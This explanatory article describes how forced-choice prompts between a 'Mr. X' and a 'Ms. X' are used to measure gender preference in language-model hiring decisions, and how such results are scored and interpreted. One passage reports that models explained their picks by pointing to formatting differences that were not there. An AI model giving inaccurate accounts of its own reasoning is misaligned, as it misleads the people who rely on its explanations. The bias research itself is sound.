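# Forced choice between equally qualified men and women as a test of gender preference in language models

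## Hiring audits, callbacks and how a language model picks a candidate

In a forced choice between job applicants, a researcher gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, one vacancy and two candidates, and asks which one to call for an interview. A typical prompt contains a job advert, say for an accounts clerk, and mentions two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, who have the same skills and background. The model must name one of them and may not answer "both" or "neither". The researcher repeats the question with many adverts and uses the share of replies that name Ms. X to measure the model's gender preference.

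This version of the task comes from *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), which used 332,044 real adverts from an Indian government job portal to test six downloadable models released in 2024. All six were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The model can tell a candidate's gender only from the courtesy title before the X. The term "callback" comes from older experiments on human employers, where it has a slightly different meaning.

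### The correspondence audit

A correspondence audit is a field experiment in which researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as the name, and compare the replies. Economists use it because ordinary labour market data cannot show whether employers treat two groups differently. Employers see the whole application, while researchers with survey data see only a few variables, so a gap in outcomes may reflect something that only the employers saw. Some earlier studies used trained actors who applied in person, but two actors never match exactly, and they usually know the study's purpose. With written applications, researchers can send the same résumé to different employers and change only the name.

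*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) is the best-known audit of this kind. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent close to 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most adverts received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. They counted a callback when an employer left a phone message or sent an e-mail inviting the applicant to an interview. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time and those with African-American names 6.45 per cent, a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

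Gender was secondary in that experiment, since nearly all the applications for administrative and clerical jobs carried women's names. In sales, where both sexes applied, women received slightly more callbacks than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bertrand and Mullainathan also call their outcome measure crude because it covers only callbacks for interviews, while what ultimately matters is who gets the job and at what wage.

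Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, scaled the design up to 108 very large companies to measure how much discrimination varies between firms. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. They also used first names to vary the applicant's sex at random. Of roughly 84,000 applications, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of those with white names within 30 days and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. A Black name reduced the contact rate by an estimated 2.1 percentage points.

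The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 0.6 points in either direction. But the gap varied across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

### When an employer may call both applicants

In these field experiments, an employer may call back every applicant or none, so the callback rates for women and men need not add up to 100 per cent. In a forced choice, the model picks exactly one candidate from each pair, so the women's and men's shares of the picks always do.

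Forcing a choice can make the gap between men and women much larger. Suppose 100 vacancies each attract one man and one woman with equal qualifications. An employer who slightly prefers men might call 10 of the men and 9 of the women, a gap of one percentage point. If the same employer had to call exactly one person for every vacancy, and always decided by that slight preference, it would call all 100 men and none of the women, a gap of 100 percentage points.

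| Outcome in 100 vacancies | Both called | Only the man | Only the woman | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer free to call anyone | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Employer must call exactly one | not allowed | 100 | 0 | not allowed |

Suppose both candidates deserve the same score *q*, but the evaluator adds a small bonus *d* to the man's. If the evaluator calls everyone who scores at least *c*, only the man gets a call when *q* is at least *c* − *d* but below *c*. The callback gap is the share of vacancies where *q* falls in this range, so it shrinks as *d* shrinks. In a forced choice, the evaluator instead compares *q* + *d* with *q* and picks the man every time, however small *d* is.

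Few evaluators are that consistent. If the two scores also vary by chance, the man's share of forced choices depends on how large the bonus is relative to this noise. A 70 per cent share could come from a small bonus with little noise or a large bonus with a lot of noise. The share therefore shows which way an evaluator leans and how consistently, but not how much better a woman's application would have to be to overcome that preference.

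The change of scale also appears in real data. Bertrand and Mullainathan tabulated their results by advert as well as by applicant. Of 1,323 adverts, 1,166 led to equal treatment, mostly because nobody got a call. Another 111 employers favoured the White applicants and 46 the African-American ones. Leaving out the cases of equal treatment turns a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points into a split of 71 to 29. A forced choice would also require a winner in those cases, and the field data don't show who that would have been.

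Language models can also be tested without a forced choice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the field design to 14 models by asking for a separate yes or no on each profile. They found gender gaps of less than six percentage points in every model for which they had gender results.

### From a prompt to a name

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The program writes a whole answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

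The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In the process, it also learns facts, grammar and social associations. For example, a model trained on many sentences like the textbook's "The professor said that he" may come to link professors with male pronouns.

Many tasks can be done by comparing the probabilities of a few tokens. To classify a film fan's remark as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin put it in a prompt that ends with "is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" is more likely to come next. A forced choice between applicants works the same way. Given the advert and the instruction, the model usually assigns nearly all the probability to "Mr." and "Ms.". The probability it assigns to "Ms.", before it produces any answer, is the woman's choice probability, written *P*(Ms. | prompt).

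Getting from there to a single answer takes a rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, write the rule as

*y*ₜ = arg max *p*(*w* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens produced so far, and the maximum runs over all tokens *w*. Sampling instead draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability.

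A setting known as the temperature, *T*, makes the draw more or less random. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they again add up to one. Take a prompt for which "Mr." has probability 0.6 and "Ms." 0.4:

| Temperature | Chance of "Mr." | Chance of "Ms." |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| close to 0 | close to 100% | close to 0% |

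For this reason, people usually call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Gao and colleagues chose this setting so that each question would have one fixed answer.

The decoding rule can exaggerate a small difference, as the ban on ties does. If a model gave Mr. X a probability of 0.51 on every advert, greedy decoding would name him every time and the women's share would be zero. Sampling at temperature 1 would put that share at about 49 per cent. Interpreting a share of named candidates therefore requires knowing the temperature. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi do not report one, but they do record the token probabilities next to the answers, which partly makes up for the omission.

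A language model that has only been pretrained does not reliably do what a prompt asks. Developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning. They also train it on human judgements of its answers, partly so that it declines requests that people consider harmful or discriminatory. These two kinds of training can conflict in a forced choice. Following the instruction means naming a candidate, but a model that has learned to avoid discrimination may reply that it cannot choose between people based on gender.

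How often a model refuses depends on the model and the question. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to make a range of decisions about people from different social groups, and the models refused in about 20 per cent of the tests. A forced-choice prompt discourages refusal by listing the permitted answers and asking for nothing else. Jurafsky and Martin recommend listing the possible answers to improve performance on ordinary tasks.

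### Why researchers turned to forced choice

The most obvious advantage of a forced choice over a field audit is that it takes less work. Field auditors have to write believable résumés, set up phone lines and wait for replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the weekly supply of suitable new vacancies was the main limit on how many résumés they could send. Kline and colleagues worked in five waves with a team of student volunteers, and had to stop for several months during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forced choice needs only the advert and one sentence about the candidates. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made 40,177,324 queries, or 121 for every advert in their collection. In most of these they told the model to take on a personality trait or to answer as a historical figure. That many queries let them compare hundreds of occupations, whereas earlier résumé tests of language models had covered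 perhaps three or ten.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also argue that an explicit label measures gender more directly than a name does. A first name can hint at social class as well as gender, so a reaction to the name may partly be a reaction to class. "Mr." and "Ms." avoid most of this. Field evidence suggests that the problem is real but perhaps modest, at least with human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a first name's callback rate and the education of mothers who gave their children that name. Kline and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that all first names within a given race and sex had the same effect. Language models may well be more sensitive to such hints than a busy recruiter. However, when everything else is equal, the title is the only difference between the candidates, which makes the purpose of the question easy to recognise. Chaturvedi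 and Chaturvedi regard experiments with real résumés as a valuable complement to their method.

Bai and colleagues argue that choosing between two people reveals biases that judging each person alone can miss. They note that GPT-4, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, showed hardly any bias on standard tests. In one of these, it correctly answered 98 per cent of ambiguous questions by saying there was not enough information. They found more bias when they asked models to divide two roles between two people. In one task, a married couple, Julia and Ben, were to run one workshop on weddings and one on management, and across the eight models men tended to get the career-related workshop.

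The premise that comparisons are more revealing comes from psychological research on people and needs to be tested on language models. The workshop task also differs from a hiring decision because Julia and Ben each get a workshop, so the answer depends on which role the model associates with which gender. When only one candidate can get an interview, a model could favour women for every job on the list without holding any stereotype about which jobs suit them.

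## What makes two candidates equally qualified

A forced choice can reveal a gender preference only if nothing else about the two candidates gives the model a reason to choose. Some researchers state in the prompt that the man and the woman are equally qualified, and show no applications. Others give the model two résumés, written so that neither gender has the better one on average.

### Equality stated in the prompt

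Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tell the model in the prompt that the two candidates are equally qualified. The job adverts they use come from National Career Services, a free portal that India's Ministry of Labour and Employment runs, and were active between July 2020 and November 2022. Service jobs make up 93 per cent of the adverts, and full-time posts make up 81 per cent. The adverts are short, with a median of 65 words, and about 43 per cent specify no level of education.

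The six models are Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Granite 3.1 from IBM, Ministral from Mistral, and Gemma 2 from Google. Each has between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The prompt describes Mr. X and Ms. X as "both having same skills and background", requests a two-word answer and ends with the job's title and description. It names Mr. X first, both when introducing the applicants and when listing the permitted answers. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also ran a version with Ms. X first, which changed some models' answers a great deal. They classified each reply by searching it for "Mr." and "Ms.", and counted a reply with both or neither as an abstention.

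With such a prompt, the model can base its choice only on the advert, the title and the order. The advert is the same for both candidates, so it can favour one of them only if the model associates something in it with gender, such as construction work with men. The order stays fixed within each version of the prompt, so it can push all the answers in one direction but can't explain on its own why a model picks the man for one advert and the woman for another.

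The main advantage of this design is that neither candidate can have a better résumé by accident. But the wording makes the candidates equal only to each other, and the model isn't told that they meet the job's requirements.

The model also has to treat the candidates as equally qualified. *Acmite* (2026), which presents a method for reducing gender bias in language models, includes an example in which a model did not. The prompt described a man and a woman with equivalent experience and identical scores at every stage of an interview, and asked the model to continue the story. The unmodified model added another interview, in which the woman showed "exceptional creativity" and the man "strong analytical skills", and then had the committee choose the woman. This is a single example, and a model is more likely to invent details when asked for a story than when asked for two words. Still, if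 a model did invent such differences before giving a two-word answer, the answer would not show it.

Some job adverts express a preference for men or for women, so a man and a woman with the same skills do not equally match what the employer has asked for. In the Indian data, 3,065 adverts express a preference for men and 3,338 for women, together 1.93 per cent of the total.

### Equality built into résumés

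Researchers who use résumés have to make the candidates equal without a reliable measure of how good each one is. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* with a correspondence experiment on language models. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The eight versions of an application were therefore equal in quality.

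*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, had models evaluate each résumé under twelve male and twelve female names. Gao and colleagues used paired profiles with the same education, employment history and age.

In these three studies, the model evaluates one application at a time, so the duplicates never appear together. A forced choice would present both at once, and identical résumés under different names would look like a mistake or a test. The researcher therefore needs two résumés that differ in text but give neither gender an advantage.

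**Name swapping.** *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) paired different résumés from the same profession. Language models wrote ten résumés for each of 70 professions and were told to leave out names and gender cues. Rozado put a man's name on one résumé in each pair and a woman's on the other, asked a model which candidate better suited a job description, then swapped the names and asked again in a new conversation.

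The two résumés do not have to be equally good for this to work. Suppose the model gives résumé A a score of *a* and résumé B a score of *b*, and adds a bonus *w* for a woman's name:

| | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman has résumé A, man has résumé B | *a* + *w* | *b* |
| Woman has résumé B, man has résumé A | *b* + *w* | *a* |

The woman leads by (*a* − *b*) + *w* in the top row and by (*b* − *a*) + *w* in the bottom row. Averaging the two cancels the difference in quality and leaves a lead of *w*. If résumé A is listed first in both prompts, any bonus for being listed first also cancels, because the woman and the man each get it once.

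A forced choice records only which candidate won. If a model with no gender preference compares two résumés twice, with the names swapped the second time, it picks the better résumé both times, so the woman and the man each win once. The result is the same if the model favours women but the bonus it gives them is smaller than the difference in quality between the résumés. The woman wins twice only when the bonus is larger than that difference.

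Random variation weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it. Suppose the chance of picking the woman is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴸ), where *L* is her lead, and the bonus *w* is 0.5. With two equally good résumés, she wins 62 per cent of the time. If the résumés differ by 2 points, she wins 92 per cent of the time with the better one and 18 per cent with the worse one, an average of 55 per cent. The model's preference is the same in both cases, but it looks weaker when the résumés differ in quality. Name swapping prevents a difference in quality from being mistaken for a gender preference, but it doesn't prevent a real preference from being underestimated.

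**Reworded copies.** Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, define equal qualification formally. For a given job, they divide everything that might be true of a candidate into relevant attributes *X*⁺, such as skills and degrees, and irrelevant attributes *X*⁻, such as name, gender and unrelated hobbies. Every attribute belongs to exactly one of the two sets. If *f*(*c*) is the set of attributes that candidate *c* has, two rules follow:

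- Strict preference: if *f*(*c*) ∩ *X*⁺ ⊃ *f*(*c*′) ∩ *X*⁺, then *c* ranks above *c*′. In words, *c* has every relevant attribute that *c*′ has and at least one more.
- Indifference: if *f*(*c*) ∩ *X*⁺ = *f*(*c*′) ∩ *X*⁺, then the two are equally qualified.

Suppose a job calls for Python and SQL. A candidate who knows both ranks above one who knows only Python, and two candidates who know only Python are equal. If one knows only Python and the other only SQL, neither candidate's skills include the other's, so the rules don't rank them. Many real pairs of applicants are probably like this, with each applicant stronger in some respect. "Equally qualified" in this formal sense is therefore much narrower than a recruiter's judgment that two people are about equally good.

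To get pairs that satisfy the rules, Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and split each into required and preferred qualifications. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote résumés that met all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. Removing one to three required qualifications produced a weaker candidate, and adding one to three preferred ones produced a stronger one.

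For equal pairs, Castleman and colleagues had a model reword and reorder a base résumé without changing its qualifications. They told the model to keep the same number of past jobs and stay within about 10 per cent of the original length. They then attached different cues of gender and race to the copies and put them in random order. This gave 4,448 pairs, half with names as cues and half with awards or memberships. They checked 26 reworded pairs and 54 unequal ones by hand, and removed four pairs with minor errors.

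Rewording can still make one copy clearer or more persuasive. Under the definition, that difference is irrelevant to the job, though it might matter to an employer hiring a writer. It does little harm to a comparison of men and women as long as neither gender tends to get the better-written copy.

The correct answer for an equal pair under these rules is a tie. When the model must choose, Castleman and colleagues accept either candidate and require only that each group be chosen about half the time. No single forced choice is therefore wrong by this standard, and only the pattern over many pairs can be evidence of bias.

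### What a gender cue conveys besides gender

Even when the candidates' qualifications are equal, the researcher has to tell the model which candidate is the woman, and most ways of doing so also convey other information.

| Gender cue | Example | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Ms. X | Very little |
| First name | Emily or Lakisha | Ethnicity, class, age, region |
| Gender field | Gender: Female | A country where such fields are customary |
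| Pronouns | she/her | Age, social views |
| Association or award | President of a society for women in computing | Leadership, professional recognition |

Of the details in a candidate's profile, the first name conveys the most besides gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) reviews the validity and ethical problems of using names to represent gender or race. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models reported what they inferred from a set of names. All four agreed on the gender of 93 per cent of the names and identified the intended race every time. They disagreed about social status, with one model reading 93 per cent of the names associated with Black Americans as lower status and a Qwen model reading none of them that way. No model read a name associated with White Americans as lower status.

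A comparison of men and women can avoid some of this by keeping race constant. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), the men and women within each racial group have the same surname, and each group has 40 first names. Using many names also keeps one unusual name from skewing the result. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty full names for each combination of race and gender, and found that particular names had small effects.

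Averaging results over many names does not remove a difference between the lists as a whole. For example, first names go in and out of fashion, so a list of women's names may suggest younger people than the list of men's names it is compared with. Stating the same age on both profiles, as Gao and colleagues do, largely removes that problem.

Extra information in a name does not always affect the answer. *Invisible Filters* (2025) tested interview transcripts with Indian names that signal gender, region and caste. Across four models, region and caste had no statistically significant effect on the scores. Gender had small effects on two scores, hireability and positive impression, but the effects disappeared in follow-up comparisons of individual groups.

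A gender field is harder to misread than a name. Rozado notes that it is customary on résumés in China, Japan, South Korea and several Middle Eastern countries, and in some traditional formats in India and Germany. It would stand out on a British or American résumé and might draw the model's attention to gender. When Rozado added the field to résumés that already had gendered names, the models' preference for women grew slightly.

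Pronouns listed after a name convey more than gender. Rozado added "he/him" or "she/her" after one candidate's name in each pair, and the models chose that candidate somewhat more often, whether it was the man or the woman. The first name had usually made the gender clear already, so the models were probably responding to the presence of pronouns. Gaebler and colleagues used pronouns less conspicuously, changing only those already in the application, for example where a teacher quoted a colleague's description of him or her.

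Awards and memberships are the hardest cues to separate from merit. For a software engineer, Castleman and colleagues used entries such as "President, Society of European Women in Computer Science" for a White woman and "Chair, European Computer Science Society" for a White man. The main text describes these cues as irrelevant to the candidate's qualifications, but the appendix describes them as relevant to the profession. The appendix seems closer to a recruiter's view, since leading a professional society suggests experience and standing.

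Both candidates in a pair receive such an entry, which partly balances the cues, but the woman's society names her gender and the man's does not. A model might reasonably rate a women's society and a general one differently even if it had no gender preference. Castleman and colleagues found that models generally declared fewer ties with these cues than with names. This may reflect a stronger response to gender or a real difference between the achievements.

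Each cue carries its own extra information, so results from one may not hold for another. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, legal or salary advice. They measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question compared with a version without any cue. They then checked whether two cues for the same group changed the answers to the same questions.

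Results from different lists of names correlated at about 0.99. Results from names and from explicit labels such as "Black male" correlated at about 0.84, and results from earlier conversations with a user from the group correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.7. These figures are for race, but Tonneau and colleagues report similar patterns for gender. For some questions, even the direction of the gap between groups depended on the cue.

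The cue in those prompts described the person asking for advice, not a job candidate, so the correlations may differ in a hiring test. They are still a reason for caution when comparing a study that uses "Ms. X" with one that uses women's first names.

### Unisex names, gendered résumés and unequal obstacles

Rozado identifies five unisex names among the 220 on the lists: Jordan, Cameron, Alexis, Taylor and Ashley. If a model takes a man called Taylor for a woman, it treats the pair as two women, and its choice doesn't measure gender preference. If names were drawn at random, about 4.5 per cent of pairs would contain at least one of these five. Even if the model chose at random in all of those pairs, a 60 per cent preference for women would fall only to about 59.5 per cent.

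A larger share of ambiguous names would matter more, so it is worth checking which gender the model infers from them. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's gender. Their usable answers closely matched the intended genders, although some of the weaker models often refused or gave unusable replies.

**A résumé can read as male whatever name is on it.** Applications often contain many other signs of gender. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges from the real applications, along with mentions of a husband or wife or of being a mother or father, but a statistical model could still predict the applicant's gender almost as well as before. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar finding for nine downloadable language models, that résumés without identifying details still revealed demographic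 identity through their prose.

Hobbies and activities can reveal a candidate's gender to a model even when a résumé has no name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, but no names. They chose stereotypical examples, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. The models identified the intended gender, scoring between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. When the researchers removed the details one category at a time, they found that hobbies and activities were the main clues to gender.

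Tan and colleagues compared each résumé with a neutral version that lacked the added section, rather than comparing men's and women's résumés directly. They presented each pair in both orders and allowed ties. The neutral version is shorter as well as less gendered, so a résumé may beat it partly because it contains more information. Comparing the men's and women's win rates is more informative. Win rates differed less by gender than by ethnicity.

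Name swapping can miss a preference for résumé details that are more common among men or among women. Suppose résumé A mentions a robotics club and résumé B a dance group, and the two are otherwise equally strong. A model that always prefers the robotics club picks A under both names, so it chooses the man once and the woman once and appears neutral. But if most real applicants who list a robotics club are men, the same model will mostly select men.

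When a model favors a candidate for a detail associated with gender, such as membership in a robotics club, whether this is gender bias depends partly on the job. The club may be relevant for an engineer and irrelevant for an accountant. Gaebler and colleagues argue that changing only the name usually gives a conservative measure of unequal treatment, because a model can ignore the name and still respond to other signs of gender. Reworded copies of one résumé keep these details the same for both candidates, which isolates the effect of the gender cue, but they cannot show how the model would treat the different résumés that real men and women submit.

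A model might assume that women face more obstacles than men in earning the same credentials. It could then infer that a woman is more able than a man with the same résumé, and its choice would rest on that estimate of ability.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a résumé's score *x* equals the candidate's ability, minus the cost *h* of any obstacles, plus random noise. If ability and noise follow normal distributions, the best estimate of ability is

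(1 − *λ*)*μ* + *λ*(*x* + *h*),

where *μ* is the average ability in the candidate's group and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in *x* within the group that comes from ability. Let *λ* be 0.5 and assume that both groups have the same average ability. If the model believes that obstacles cost women 4 points and men none, it will rate the woman 2 points above a man with the same résumé.

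The same formula can favour the man. If the model assumes that there are no obstacles but that women in the field have an average ability 4 points lower than men's, it will rate the woman 2 points below the man. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which an evaluator uses beliefs about a group to fill in what is unknown about an individual.

Castleman and colleagues' indifference rule excludes both inferences. Under the rule, gender is irrelevant, so it may not change how the evaluator interprets the relevant attributes. This is a choice about what fair treatment requires, and someone who thinks employers should take obstacles into account could reject it. But the rule has the advantage of treating both kinds of inference alike.

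Stating in the prompt that the candidates are equal leaves less room for this reasoning than giving them identical résumés, which are only evidence of skill. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi describe their candidates as having the same skills and background. "Background" could include the obstacles they faced, although a model might take it to mean only education and work history.

The answer to a forced choice cannot show whether a model reasons in this way or simply prefers one gender. The model's explanations may not help much either, since Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes cited better formatting when the two résumés were formatted similarly. A more direct test would be to tell the model that both candidates faced the same obstacles. A preference based on assumed obstacles should then shrink, while a simple preference for women should remain.

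## The female callback rate and the probabilities behind it

The female callback rate is the share of women among the candidates a model picks. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi calculate it as

FCR = *N*(Ms.) / (*N*(Ms.) + *N*(Mr.)),

where *N*(Ms.) is the number of adverts for which the model names Ms. X, and *N*(Mr.) the number for which it names Mr. X. Abstentions appear in neither count. Llama 3.1, for example, abstained on 5.88 per cent of the 332,044 adverts. That left about 312,500 picks, of which about 128,200 were women, or 41.02 per cent.

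Searching for "Mr." or "Ms." to identify the picks works well for the two-word answers the prompt specifies, but it can misclassify longer ones. It would count "I cannot favour Ms. X because of her gender" as a pick of the woman, and "Ms. X rather than Mr. X" as an abstention because it contains both titles. Such replies are probably rare here because the prompt is so explicit. Anyone who reuses the search with a looser prompt should read a sample of the replies.

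With Mr. X listed first, the six models had these rates:

| Model | Female callback rate |
|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.39% |
| Qwen | 17.30% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.02% |
| Granite | 61.33% |
| Llama 3 | 73.24% |
| Gemma | 87.33% |

The paper's abstract states that "most models tend to favor men", but three of the six picked the woman more often than the man. The six female callback rates average 46.9 per cent. In their results section, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi describe Gemma, Llama 3 and Granite as typically favouring women. The abstract's claim fits the pay results somewhat better, since most of the models recommended women for lower-paid jobs after adjustment for each model's overall lean towards men or women.

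If the adverts are independent, chance moves each rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it cannot explain the differences between models. However, using many adverts does not remove effects of the prompt itself. When Ms. X was listed first, Ministral's rate rose from 1.39 to 99.86 per cent.

### What the rate leaves out

Suppose a model picks the woman for all 50 adverts for nurses and the man for all 50 adverts for builders. Its female callback rate is 50 per cent, although it decides every case by gender. A model that ignores gender and picks either candidate with equal probability has the same expected rate.

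The dissimilarity index, which Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report alongside the callback rate, separates these two models. It compares how the women and the men picked are spread over occupations:

*D* = ½ Σ | *f*ₒ/*F* − *m*ₒ/*M* |.

Here *f*ₒ is the number of women picked in occupation *o*, *F* is the number of women picked overall, *m*ₒ and *M* are the same counts for men, and the sum runs over all occupations. In the example, the first model picks only women for nursing and only men for building, so *D* = ½(1 + 1) = 1. The coin-tossing model picks about half of each group for each occupation, so *D* is close to 0.

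The index doesn't measure a model's overall preference for men or women. A model that picks the woman for nine out of ten nursing jobs and nine out of ten building jobs also has an index of 0, so an analyst needs both the index and the female callback rate.

The index can also come out too high when a model picks very few people of one gender. Ministral picked the woman for only about 4,600 adverts, and the occupational classification that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used has 867 detailed categories. Even if those picks were random, they would not be spread over the categories in exactly the same proportions as the picks of men. Part of Ministral's index of 0.50, the highest of the six models, may come from this random variation.

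Neither measure shows how strongly the model preferred one candidate for any single advert. A win for Ms. X adds one to *N*(Ms.) whether it is narrow or overwhelming.

### From the choice to its probability

The callback rate also depends on the decoding rule. If a model gives "Ms." a probability of 0.51 on every advert, the rate is 100 per cent with greedy decoding and about 51 per cent with sampling at temperature 1. It is about 52 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60 per cent at 0.1.

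The next table compares this model with three others.

| Probability of "Ms." | Rate with greedy decoding | Rate with sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on every advert | 100% | 51% |
| 0.99 on every advert | 100% | 99% |
| 0.51 on half the adverts, 0.49 on the rest | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 on half the adverts, 0.01 on the rest | 50% | 50% |

Greedy decoding makes a nearly indifferent model look the same as one that is almost certain to name the woman. Sampling separates those two, but the two models in the lower half of the table have a female callback rate of 50 per cent under either method. One barely distinguishes between men and women, while the other almost always chooses the gender according to the advert.

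The choice probabilities distinguish all four. Their average over the adverts is the rate to expect from sampling at temperature 1, and their spread shows how much the preference varies between adverts. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used these probabilities to study Llama 3.1, whose rate of 41 per cent was the closest to half. They trained a statistical model to predict the probability of choosing the woman from the words in the advert. On adverts not used in training, the words accounted for 49.8 per cent of the variation. Llama 3.1 was therefore responding systematically to the adverts, which its overall rate could not have shown.

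Neither the share of picks nor the choice probability measures how far the model rates one candidate above the other, because a small but very consistent preference can also make either value high.

### The decision threshold and callback parity

An analyst who has the probabilities can use a decision threshold, written *ρ*, instead of the model's own answer to decide who gets the interview. The analyst then counts the woman as chosen for an advert whenever her choice probability is above *ρ*.

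Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi calculate the woman's probability of being chosen from the title the model wrote and the probability it gave that title. If the model wrote "Ms.", they use that probability directly. If it wrote "Mr.", they subtract the probability from 1, so a man picked with probability 0.7 leaves 0.3 for the woman. They then compare the woman's probability with a threshold, *ρ*, and recalculate the callback rate for each of 99 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99.

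An invented set of six adverts shows what happens when the threshold moves:

| Job | Woman's choice probability | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.95 | Woman | Woman |
| Receptionist | 0.90 | Woman | Woman |
| Teacher | 0.85 | Woman | Woman |
| Accountant | 0.75 | Woman | Man |
| Driver | 0.65 | Woman | Man |
| Welder | 0.40 | Man | Man |

At a threshold of 0.5, women get five of the six jobs, a rate of 83 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.8 gives them three, a rate of 50 per cent, which is callback parity. Changing the threshold doesn't change the order of the jobs, only which of them go to women.

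Subtracting from 1 assumes that the two titles share all the probability, as they nearly do in these models. When a model might also refuse, the method can give two different values for the same advert. Suppose "Mr." has a probability of 0.5, "Ms." has 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 goes to words that begin a refusal. The woman's probability is then recorded as 0.3 if the model writes "Ms.", but as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it writes "Mr.". Dividing the probability of "Ms." by the sum of both titles' probabilities gives 0.375 in either case, but it requires saving both probabilities for every advert.

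Callback parity makes it possible to compare models with very different overall leans. A model that picks the woman for nearly every job can do little sorting of men and women by occupation, so its dissimilarity index is hard to compare with that of a balanced model. With all six models set to a female callback rate of 50 per cent, the indices ranged from about 0.21 for Granite and Qwen to 0.38 for Gemma. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi present the adjustment as a tool for policymakers who want balanced callbacks, little occupational segregation and a small wage gap, but may have to trade these aims off against each other.

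A model can name men and women equally often overall and still sort them by occupation to any degree. The model that gives every nursing job to the woman and every building job to the man is at callback parity without any adjustment. Adjusting the threshold to reach parity can also produce results far from what the model would do in use. Ministral almost never named the woman when Mr. X came first, so reaching parity requires a threshold far below 0.5. Many jobs then count as the woman's even though the model would nearly always have named the man.

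For some models, no threshold splits the jobs evenly between men and women. If the woman's probability is 0.51 on every advert, any threshold below 0.51 gives her all the jobs, and any threshold of 0.51 or higher gives her none.

### Noisy and sharp links between probability and answer

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also used thresholds to check how closely each model's written answers followed its probabilities. For each model, they chose the threshold that reproduced its original callback rate and recalculated the dissimilarity index. If the answers closely followed the probabilities, the two values of the index should be similar.

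| Model | Index from written answers | Index from probabilities, at the same callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemma | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Granite | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Qwen | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that in Llama 3 and Qwen, a higher probability for a title was only weakly associated with the model writing it. The link was sharp in Gemma and Granite, which rarely wrote a title unless its probability exceeded 20 per cent. For Ministral the cut-off was about 37 per cent.

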